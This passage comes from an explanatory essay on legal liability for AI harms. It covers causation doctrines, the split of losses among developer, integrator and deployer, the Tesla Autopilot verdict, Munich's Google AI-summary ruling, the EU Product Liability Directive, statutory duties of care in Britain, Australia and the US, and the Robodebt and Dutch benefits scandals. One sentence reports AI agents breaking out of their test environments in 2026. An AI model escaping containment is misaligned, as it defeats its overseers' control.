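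English courts have another exception for harm that builds up. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker developed a lung disease after breathing silica dust, and his employer's breach was responsible for only some of that dust. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the unlawful dust had materially contributed to the disease. This exception could help the man who became dependent on a companion chatbot over a year, if two developers' models had powered it in turn. It is less useful for a single wrong answer, because a company's breach either caused that answer or did not.

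In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords went further for workers who had developed mesothelioma after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused the cancer, so the court required proof only that each employer had materially increased the risk. Judges have kept this exception narrow, and a claimant would struggle to extend it to AI merely because the evidence was poor.

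American courts sometimes reverse the burden of proof. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit his eye. He couldn't prove who had fired it, so the court required each hunter to prove that the pellet wasn't his. The rule would suit a case where two companies were both careless and either company's model might have written the harmful answer. It fits less well if only one company was careless.

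California's supreme court also shifted the burden of proof in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), after a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard. A lifeguard might have saved them, and would have been a witness. Since the motel's breach had deprived the family of evidence, the motel had to prove that the breach did not cause the deaths. A company that should have kept logs of its chatbot's conversations, but didn't, is in a similar position. This seems the most promising of the exceptions for AI, because the companies decide what to record and how long to keep an old model.

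Market-share liability is a less natural fit. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman alleged that she had developed a tumour because her mother took the drug DES during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, often to the same formula, and she couldn't identify the one that made her mother's pills. California's supreme court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay according to its share unless it proved that it couldn't have made the pills.

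AI models don't share a formula, and the integrator's records will usually show which model it used. After a fraud with a cloned voice, though, it may be impossible to tell which of several programs the criminal used. Market share could then be a poor measure of the risk each company created, because some of the programs may have had good safeguards and nobody may know how many people use the ones that anyone can download.

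### Dividing a $10 million loss

Suppose the woman's loss is $10 million, she was not at fault, and the court assigns 30% of the blame to the developer, 50% to the integrator and 20% to the council as deployer. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full amount from any of them. Whoever pays can then seek a contribution from the others. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes her only its own share.

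The rules give the same final result if everyone can pay. They differ if the integrator is insolvent and has no insurance:

| Rule | Developer pays | Integrator pays | Deployer pays | She receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule, all solvent | $3m | $5m | $2m | $10m |
| Joint and several, integrator insolvent | $6m | $0 | $4m | $10m |
| Proportionate, integrator insolvent | $3m | $0 | $2m | $5m |

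The second row assumes that the developer and the council split the missing $5 million in the same 30:20 ratio as their blame. If she collected everything from the developer, the developer could recover $4 million from the council.

English law generally uses joint and several liability for a single injury that can't be divided. American states vary. In ordinary negligence cases, California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but liable for pain and suffering only in proportion to their fault. If $6 million of the woman's loss was economic and $4 million was for pain and suffering, she would receive $8 million.

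Under proportionate liability, the injured person bears the loss if the integrator is insolvent, even though she had no say in who built the chatbot. Joint liability puts that loss on the developer, which could have asked the integrator for proof of insurance before selling it access to the model. This can look unfair to a developer that was 5% to blame and has to pay for everything. A developer with thousands of small customers might also refuse to supply some of them, which would be a real drawback, but somebody has to bear the risk that a small company can't pay for the harm it does.

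### Tesla's Autopilot verdict

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how proportionate liability affects people who did nothing wrong. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. His car hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

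On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, Fintool reports. It was the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by WSHB, a law firm that represents defendants. The jury valued the losses at about $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

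Florida generally uses proportionate liability, so the claimants couldn't collect McGee's 67% share from Tesla. Under joint and several liability, Tesla could have owed them the whole $129 million, before punitive damages, and could then have sought a contribution from McGee.

Causation was difficult to settle because McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode part of Autopilot. The claimants said Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road, used a camera to check that they were watching the road, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), a brief from business groups supporting Tesla's appeal, argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that braking for obstacles outside the lane can make a car stop for dangers that aren't there.

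The reply about 2019 cars is a stronger argument about what Tesla should have designed than about causation. A car that refused to run Autopilot on that road might have prevented the crash because McGee would have known he had to drive. The jury could have thought he would have reached for his phone anyway, but it evidently did not.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce still listed the case as pending there in August. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would cut punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. A bill to limit the liability of companies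 that make driver-assistance systems died in a Florida Senate committee in March, according to Electrek, but its sponsor can bring it back.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages have no legal basis when the jury blamed the driver most. That doesn't follow, since they depend on how badly Tesla behaved, not on whether the driver behaved worse. The Chamber makes a more serious argument, that Florida law does not allow punitive damages against a company that met every industry standard.

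### Should the user have checked?

McGee's carelessness reduced what other people could recover, but a claimant's own carelessness can also reduce her damages. English courts reduce them by whatever amount seems fair, and in *Froom v Butcher* (1976) the Court of Appeal suggested 25% for a car passenger whose injuries would have been prevented by wearing a seat belt. Many American states also reduce damages by a percentage, but some bar the claim if the claimant was mostly to blame. Florida has done so in most negligence cases since 2023.

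AI companies often warn users to check important answers. Whether ignoring the warning is careless should depend on what the product invites people to do. Air Canada told the tribunal in Jake Moffatt's case that the correct fare policy was on another page of its website. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

A German court rejected a similar argument from Google in a judgment dated 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). Google's search box had suggested the German word for "scam" alongside the name of a Munich publisher's online shop. People who ran that search got an AI summary that began with "yes", accused the publisher of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions, and linked it to companies it had no connection with. The court noted that none of the pages Google cited made that link.

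Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that someone who makes a false statement isn't normally excused just because readers could discover the truth with more research. It compared the AI summary to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without opening the paper. The summary made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everybody had to check every link.

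The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims or face fines of up to €250,000 per violation. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The court treated the summary as Google's own statement, so Google couldn't rely on the protections for companies that merely host or link to other people's content. Google said it would appeal, according to ASIS International.

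The ruling helps careless users less than the headlines might suggest. It was an interim order to stop a publication, which does not require fault under German law, and nobody sought damages. Google's users could have checked the summary, but the claimants, the publisher and a related company, had no way to make them do so. A user who relied on a false summary and sued Google could quote the court's reasoning, but a judge could still reduce her damages for carelessness. The woman with diabetes might face a reduction if she ignored a clear warning about medical advice, though probably a smaller one if the chatbot had sounded certain.

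### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) removes some of these difficulties for people injured by defective products. It covers products that go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. Liability is strict, but the injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or the law requires, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after sale.

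Software now counts as a product, whether or not the customer pays for it. The main exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by saying that a defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from an update under its control or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

It is less certain that a chatbot's wrong answer makes the software defective. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column telling readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured, but the court held that inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company could say that an insulin answer is also just advice. The woman would reply that her complaint is about how the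 software works, and that the new directive, unlike the old one, expressly covers software. Her argument seems stronger, but courts will have to decide.

The directive also helps claimants get evidence. Once a claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs or test results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets. Courts must presume that the product was defective if:

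- the company fails to disclose the evidence it should;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must presume causation. It must also presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The directive doesn't define "likely". If it meant "more likely than not", the presumption would add very little, so courts may well accept a lower probability. A lower threshold could help a claimant when nobody can reproduce an AI system's answer. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

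Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, a breach of them could probably trigger the presumption about safety rules. (The abandoned AI Liability Directive would have eased the burden of proof in negligence claims.)

Several companies can be liable under the directive for the same damage, including the manufacturer of the product, the manufacturer of a defective component and, if a manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer. Their liability is joint and several, and they can't exclude it by contract with the injured person. The injured person's own carelessness can reduce what she recovers, but a third party's can't, so a rule like Florida's would not have applied to Naibel Benavides's family.

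In the $10 million example, the insolvent integrator would be the manufacturer. The woman could collect the full amount from the developer if its model was a defective component that made the chatbot defective. If the model was sound and the integrator had used it badly, the developer would owe her nothing under the directive. The council would be liable as a manufacturer only if it had the chatbot made for it or presented itself as the maker, but she could still sue the council for negligence. EU countries may use schemes to compensate people when a liable company is insolvent, but the directive doesn't require them to.

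A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. Developers of unpredictable models will probably rely on this defence, though EU countries can restrict it in some circumstances.

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data, along with the financial losses that follow from them. Personal injury includes psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so loneliness alone would not be enough for the man who depends on his chatbot. The directive doesn't cover damage to the defective product itself, to property used only for work or to data used for work. Companies can't claim for their own losses, which excludes the Munich publisher and Hugging Face. The directive also gives no compensation for pure economic loss, or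 for discrimination or a loss of privacy by itself, so the man who missed out on housing support would still have to sue under national law.

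## How does a duty of care written into statute differ from one made by courts?

People can sue for negligence only after harm has occurred. A legislature can create a duty of care that a regulator enforces before then, and Britain has imposed one on almost every employer for half a century.

### The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974

In 1972 a committee led by Lord Robens told the British government that the country had too much workplace safety law. The committee counted nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations, and thought this detail encouraged firms to leave safety to the inspectors. Parliament responded with a general duty in the Health and Safety at Work Act. Every employer must ensure its employees' health, safety and welfare "so far as is reasonably practicable", and owes a similar duty to others whom its business may endanger, such as visitors and neighbours.

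The Court of Appeal interpreted "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. An employer may omit a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

The 1974 Act's standard is stricter than the Hand formula. Under the formula, the developer in an earlier example could reasonably do without a $1.5 million safeguard that would prevent an average of $1 million of harm a year. An employer under the Act would probably have to buy it if the harm were to people's health. In the 1980s, Britain's safety regulator told the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station that, to protect its workers, an operator might have to spend up to three times the value of the harm avoided.

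A general duty doesn't specify how a factory manager should guard a particular machine, so approved codes of practice supply the detail. Ignoring a code is not an offence in itself. But if a firm on trial did not follow the relevant part of a code, the court must find against it on that point unless the firm proves that it met the duty in some other way. A firm can therefore use a better method than the code's, but it takes the risk that a court won't accept it.

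Inspectors can order a firm to fix a breach by a deadline, or to stop an activity that risks serious injury, before any accident happens. The firm can appeal to a tribunal. Prosecutors can also act without an accident. The Science Museum in London failed to maintain its cooling towers properly, and the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease grew in the water. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the museum's conviction because it had exposed the public to the risk, although nobody proved that a passer-by had breathed in the bacteria.

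In a negligence case the injured person has the burden of proof, but in a prosecution under the 1974 Act, once the prosecutor has shown that people were at risk, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

An injured worker cannot sue for breach of the general duty, because the Act expressly rules this out. She can still sue her employer for negligence, but the state enforces the statutory duty, and she cannot waive it. In these respects the statutory duty is closer to the duty to put a CE mark on a product than to the duty established in Donoghue v Stevenson, though all three protect particular people in practice.

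The duty to outsiders, read literally, is broad enough to cover the council chatbot's insulin advice, since a council that puts a chatbot online may be exposing residents to a health risk. But safety inspectors might not consider a chatbot's answers part of their job.

### From factories to social networks

In 2018, Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former civil servant who had helped create Ofcom, proposed that Parliament apply the same model to social media. They developed the idea with the Carnegie UK Trust, a charitable foundation. They compared a social network to a workplace or another space open to the public. The company builds the space and chooses its rules, and those choices affect how people treat one another there. They argued that the company should therefore take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, under a regulator's supervision.

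The regulator would look at the company's systems and not rule on individual posts. The company would identify the risks, act on them, measure whether the harm had fallen, and repeat the process. Woods and Perrin admired the 1974 Act because it had outlasted enormous changes in technology. It describes the result that employers must aim for and mostly leaves the method to them. (Deaths at work have also fallen a long way since it passed, though heavy industry has shrunk too.)

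The comparison is weak in two ways. Harm from a post is harder to agree on than an injury like a crushed hand, because the same post about self-harm may distress one reader and comfort another. A company that runs a social network is also usually being asked to protect users from each other, which courts rarely require without a special relationship. Woods and Perrin answered the second problem by arguing that the company is more than a bystander, because it decides which posts to promote and to whom.

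The government adopted the idea of a single duty in 2019. By the time the Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, it had more than 200 sections and many separate duties. A service on which users can see each other's content must:

- assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, and take proportionate steps to prevent and remove it;
- work out whether children are likely to use the service, and if so protect them from specified kinds of harmful content;
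- let people report content and complain;
- consider users' freedom of expression and privacy;
- keep records of its assessments and decisions.

The largest services have further duties, including some that protect journalism and political debate. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and can ask a court to restrict access to a service. The Act gives users no express right to damages.

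Splitting up the duty made the law more predictable but narrower. A company that adopts all the relevant measures in Ofcom's codes counts as complying with the duties they cover, which makes each code a safe harbour. If the company's own risk assessment identifies a danger that the codes do not mention, the company has little legal reason to address it, whereas a single general duty would have required it to.

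### How far the Online Safety Act reaches chatbots

Parliament wrote the 2023 Act mainly for social networks and search engines. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the Act also covers AI tools that search several websites or databases, and some chatbots, such as those that users create and share. Services that generate pornography have to check their users' ages. But the Act does not cover a chatbot that talks to one person at a time, does not search the web and cannot produce pornography.

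The gap became a political problem in January 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of women and children so that they appeared undressed. Ofcom could investigate the social network X, where the pictures spread, but said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. In February the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to bring all chatbot providers under the duties on illegal content.

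That change would not help either of the council's residents, because giving an adult bad advice about insulin or rent isn't illegal. It also wouldn't help the man who became dependent on a companion chatbot, unless the chatbot's messages were illegal. A general duty to take reasonable care in designing a chatbot could cover all three cases.

### Australia's two duties

Australia's government committed to a general "digital duty of care" in November 2024. Delia Rickard, a former consumer-protection regulator, had reviewed the country's online safety law that year and recommended a single duty of care for online services, with fines of up to A$50 million or 5% of global turnover. The government was still consulting on the duty's design a year later.

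New South Wales went further with employers early in 2026, when its parliament added a duty to the state's workplace safety act, which descends from the British one. A business that uses a "digital work system" to allocate work must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that doing so does not put workers' health and safety at risk. The term covers algorithms, AI, automation and online platforms. The business must consider whether the system discriminates or creates unreasonable workloads, targets or surveillance.

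Suppose a warehouse's software raises a worker's hourly target each time she beats it. Under negligence law, she could sue only after she had injured her back, and she would have to prove that the targets caused the injury. Under a statutory duty, an inspector could act on the targets before she was hurt. The statute also lets union officials inspect the system if they suspect a breach, a power employers opposed because it might expose confidential information. The duty falls on the deployer, which can see that the targets keep rising even if it doesn't know how the software sets them.

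### SB 1047

American legislators have proposed several statutory duties of care for technology companies. California nearly enacted one for AI developers in 2024, the same year Colorado put a duty of reasonable care into an AI law.

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An earlier version required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, changed the standard to reasonable care in August 2024, after developers complained that nobody could give such an assurance.

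Developers arguably owed much of this duty already, because ordinary negligence law covers foreseeable injuries. The bill would mainly have added written safety plans, outside audits and enforcement by the state attorney general. It would not have given injured people a new right to sue.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not they were used for something risky, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He objected more to the tier of models covered than to the duty itself. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept a computing threshold and left out the duty of reasonable care.

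### The Kids Online Safety Act

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) has made the most progress in Congress. The Senate passed an earlier version by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but it stalled in the House. Under the current Senate bill, platforms would have to take reasonable care in designing features that keep children under 17 online. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) lists eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety among the harms platforms would have to prevent.

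The House version has no duty of care. It would require platforms to have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to deal with a shorter list of harms: threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and financial deception. The House passed it 267 to 117 on 29 June 2026 as part of a larger package, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Senate bill on 5 August, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) confirms that the amended text still contains the duty.

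If a video app's endless feed kept a 13-year-old awake until three every morning, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, could ask under the Senate bill whether the company took reasonable care in designing the feed. Under the House bill, the company could point out that compulsive use is not on the list.

KOSA mainly covers social media, games, messaging and video. The same committee also approved the CHATBOT Act, which deals with AI more directly. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, the act would require parental consent for teenagers' accounts and make companies refer suicidal children to crisis services. Companies would also have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from encouraging suicidal thoughts in minors. This is a duty of reasonable care, but it covers very few dangers.

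### The AI LEAD Act and Blackburn's draft

Senators Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* lists death, illness, mental anguish, property damage and financial injury among the kinds of damage the act would cover.

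The last item would help the man who missed out on housing support. He would still have to show that the system was defective and that the defect caused his loss, but his claim would not fail just because the loss was purely financial.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, included the AI LEAD Act and KOSA in a draft of nearly 300 pages that she published in March 2026. Her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls it the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The draft would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to their users, and would repeal Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for their users' posts.

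The draft contains two different kinds of duty. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) reports that a breach of the chatbot duty, the part of the draft with "duty of care" in its title, would count as an unfair or deceptive practice and that the FTC would enforce it. Individuals cannot sue under the law on such practices, so victims could not enforce this duty themselves. They could instead claim for negligence or strict liability under the draft's separate product-liability rules, which would make developers and deployers jointly liable if both contributed to the harm. A deployer would be treated as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it.

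The chatbot duty also protects only users. Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT, would not obviously have been covered.

An outline from the previous December would have had the FTC write rules on minimum safeguards, much as codes of practice support the 1974 Act. *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, shows that it would also have displaced state laws on catastrophic risk from AI, threatening California's SB 53. The March version displaced less state law. Because it preserved the common law and many state rules, Barnes & Thornburg warned clients not to assume that they could abandon their state compliance programmes.

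Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft when she released it, and most of the bills inside it had not reached a committee vote. By June she was negotiating with the White House over a smaller package built around KOSA.

### The Senate's draft on catastrophic risk

After AI agents broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026, Senate leaders began negotiating a duty of care for the developers of the most advanced models. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that companies would have to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks". The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons.

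*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the bill would let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable care and send government auditors to test products. Nobody had explained what would count as reasonable. President Trump suggested that existing powers were enough, so it was doubtful that he would sign the bill.

The negotiators were John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had published no text by mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two weeks later the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

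Other members of Congress have since moved towards rules set by a regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals put forward by 4 December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others. That liability might give a company in Hugging Face's position a claim that it probably lacks under negligence law.

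None of these federal proposals is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then will have to be reintroduced.

### How the American proposals compare

| Proposal | Who is protected | Harms that count | Who enforces the duty | Can victims sue under it? | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The public | Mass casualties and other very large harms | California's attorney general | No | None, as it was a state bill |
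| KOSA, Senate version | Children under 17 | A list, including eating disorders and compulsive use | FTC | No | Stricter state laws survive |
| AI LEAD Act | People harmed by AI products | Physical, mental, property and financial harm | Federal and state attorneys general, and claimants | Yes | Stricter state laws survive |
| Blackburn's March draft (chatbot duty) | Chatbot users | Any reasonably foreseeable harm | FTC | No, but they could use its product-liability rules | Common law and many state rules survive |
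| Senate draft, September 2026 | The public | Catastrophic risks | Commerce Department | No such right reported | Some state laws blocked |

Of these proposals, only the AI LEAD Act would let injured people sue, as the common law does, and its sponsors describe it as product liability. The others use the language of negligence for duties that officials would enforce.

*It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI laws, uses the example of Character.AI to explain what a statutory duty would add to lawsuits by families whose children have died after using chatbots. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Disney has opened the bidding for a licence to its technology at $20 million. People with claims against a bankrupt company may recover very little, and another firm can keep using the technology without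 any federal duty to test whether it is safe for children. The group wants Congress to require companies to take reasonable care, test their chatbots for dangers to minors and publish the results, while still letting families sue.

Its argument for testing is good, but it may overstate what the duty would achieve. It suggests that a legal duty would probably have led OpenAI to find faults in ChatGPT for Teens that the charity Common Sense Media found in October. But a company can test carefully and still miss a fault, or find one and decide that fixing it would cost too much.

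### Is "reasonable care" too vague?

An industry source told Roll Call that companies are more familiar with the House bill's "reasonable" standard than with a duty of care. The complaint is strange because a duty of care normally requires reasonable care. In practice, the difference is probably that a company can show an official its written policies more easily than it can prove that a whole product is reasonably safe.

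The stronger objection to a vague statutory duty is that a regulator can enforce it before anyone is harmed. Negligence is vague too, but a court examines a particular accident and can ask what would have prevented it. A regulator acting in advance has to imagine the accident. If it can impose a large fine or block a product based on a guess, the company deserves to know beforehand what the regulator expects.

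Codes of practice are the usual way to spell out what a statutory duty requires, and British employers have worked under them for fifty years. They work best where people already understand the hazard. Machine guards and scaffolding change slowly, but a code on testing AI agents could be out of date before a regulator finished consulting on it. The delays to the EU's technical standards suggest that this is a real risk. More detailed codes also make the duty more like the fixed list it was supposed to improve on.

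Some safety campaigners have the opposite worry, that a duty of care leaves too much to the companies. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked for binding standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits, arguing that companies could not be trusted to write the rules for their own products. Under a bare duty of care, the developer first judges how much safety is enough, and a regulator with fewer experts has to show that the developer was wrong. Making the developer prove that it did enough, as employers must under the 1974 Act, would reduce that advantage.

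### Lawful speech

A company that can be punished for failing to prevent depression has a reason to hide posts about depression, including those by people who have recovered from it. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) quotes David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calling KOSA "a dangerous assault on free speech". He fears it would let the government decide which lawful speech endangers children. NetChoice, which represents large technology companies, has similar but milder objections to the House bill.

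KOSA's sponsors reply that their bill covers design features, such as endless scrolling, not what people post. They revised it in 2025 to stop the government from enforcing the duty on the basis of users' constitutionally protected speech, as EDUCAUSE Review's *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act* explains. The bill also does not require platforms to stop children from searching for something themselves.

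These are real protections, but design and content are hard to separate. Whether an endless feed contributes to an eating disorder probably depends on what the videos show, so an official who blamed a feed for one would soon have to discuss its content. In 2024 a federal appeals court found this problem in a California law on children's privacy. It held that the state probably could not require companies to assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material, because that would make the companies act as censors for the state.

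The British government met the same objection, even though Britain has no First Amendment. In 2022 it dropped a proposed duty concerning content that was legal but harmful to adults. The remaining duties can still discourage lawful speech by making small sites expensive to run. In December 2024 the operator of a long-running London cycling forum announced that the forum would close, blaming the legal risk.

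The objection is weaker for chatbots in one way, since a company that makes its own chatbot more cautious does not silence another user. But if the safest legal course is to end every conversation that mentions suicide, a teenager who only wanted to talk will be cut off. A well-drafted duty would include that among the harms to be weighed.

### Handing the power to officials

A duty of care made by courts spreads power widely, because any injured person can bring a claim and thousands of judges and juries decide what care requires. A statutory duty usually concentrates that power in one agency, whose leaders owe their jobs to politicians. In March 2025, for example, President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. Someone who trusts the present commission to decide what harms children might not trust the next one.

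Gay and transgender groups feared that conservative officials would use KOSA to remove material written for them. In 2024 the sponsors took enforcement of the duty away from state attorneys general and left it to the FTC. That satisfied some of these groups, but the protection it gives them depends on who runs the FTC. The Senate's September draft would have created an even greater power, to keep a company's main product off the market. A right to challenge the decision in court helps, but a developer that wins after six months may already have lost its customers to a competitor.

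Officials can also do too little to enforce a statute, perhaps because their agency lacks staff or its leaders are friendly with the industry. A victim who can't sue under the statute then has to rely on the common law, so it matters a great deal whether the statute leaves the common law in place. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said in June that the House's child-safety bill would let social media companies get lawsuits thrown out, including ones like those they had recently lost in New Mexico and California. The House negotiators describe their bill as a floor that states can build on. If Cantwell is right, the bill could replace a duty that courts already enforce with a requirement that companies have reasonable policies.

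## Do governments owe a duty of care to people affected by AI?

Governments use automated systems as well as regulating other people's. A department that uses software to decide who gets a benefit can harm people directly. Judges are much less willing to find a duty of care when a government has only failed to stop a company from harming people, for example when a regulator leaves a dangerous product on sale.

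### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's government used an automated system, later nicknamed Robodebt, to find people who had received too much in benefits. The software used simple arithmetic, with no machine learning. It divided a person's income from tax records evenly across the fortnights the records covered, then compared the result with what she had reported for each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. The software would assume she had earned A$500 in every fortnight of the year, so she would seem to have hidden A$500 a fortnight while on benefits. The government would then demand money from her unless she could explain the difference.

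The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Murphy (2021) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. The victims sued for negligence and for unjust enrichment, a claim that someone who took money without any right to it must return it. Murphy, a federal judge, approved a settlement of A$112 million, so he didn't decide either claim, but he had to assess how strong they were.

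Murphy thought most of the people who had paid had a good claim for unjust enrichment. The government admitted that the debts had no legal basis, so nobody had to show that it had been careless. He thought the negligence claim would probably fail. Earlier judges had held that the government owed no duty of care in benefit decisions because people could already appeal against them. The claim was also harder to win because it was for pure economic loss, and for distress without a recognised psychiatric illness. The government also argued that a duty of care would expose it to unlimited liability, but Murphy was not persuaded, because the government knew, or could find out, exactly whom it was pursuing.

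The argument about appeals looks weak in hindsight, because a tribunal repeatedly rejected the averaging method when individuals appealed, and the government kept using it against everyone else.

A public inquiry reported in 2023 and released thousands of documents. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, but the proposal that went to the Cabinet did not mention the warning. The victims then added a claim for misfeasance in public office. To win, they would have had to prove that officials knew the scheme was unlawful and would probably hurt people, or were recklessly indifferent to both. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million on top of the first (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). About 125,000 people had registered for a share (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action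 settlement approved*). Most can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or try to prove a larger loss.

No court ruled on whether the government owed these people a duty of care. Because that claim was weak, their lawyers eventually alleged something worse than carelessness, which is normally harder to prove.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority's scoring system, which treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, helped officials choose whom to investigate for childcare benefit fraud. A parent who had made a small mistake on a form might have to repay a whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their homes. Officials have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Bill Shorten (2021), then an Australian opposition politician, contrasted this with Robodebt,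 over which no minister had been sacked or demoted.

Negligence again had little to do with the outcome. The data-protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for how it had used people's nationality. Parents received at least €30,000 each, without having to prove that an official had been careless, under a scheme that parliament later wrote into law. Those who had lost more could ask for more.

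Suing would have been difficult. Dutch civil courts normally treat an official decision as lawful once the appeal deadline has passed, and many parents had missed the deadline or lost their appeals. The highest Dutch administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019.

### *Bridges v South Wales Police*

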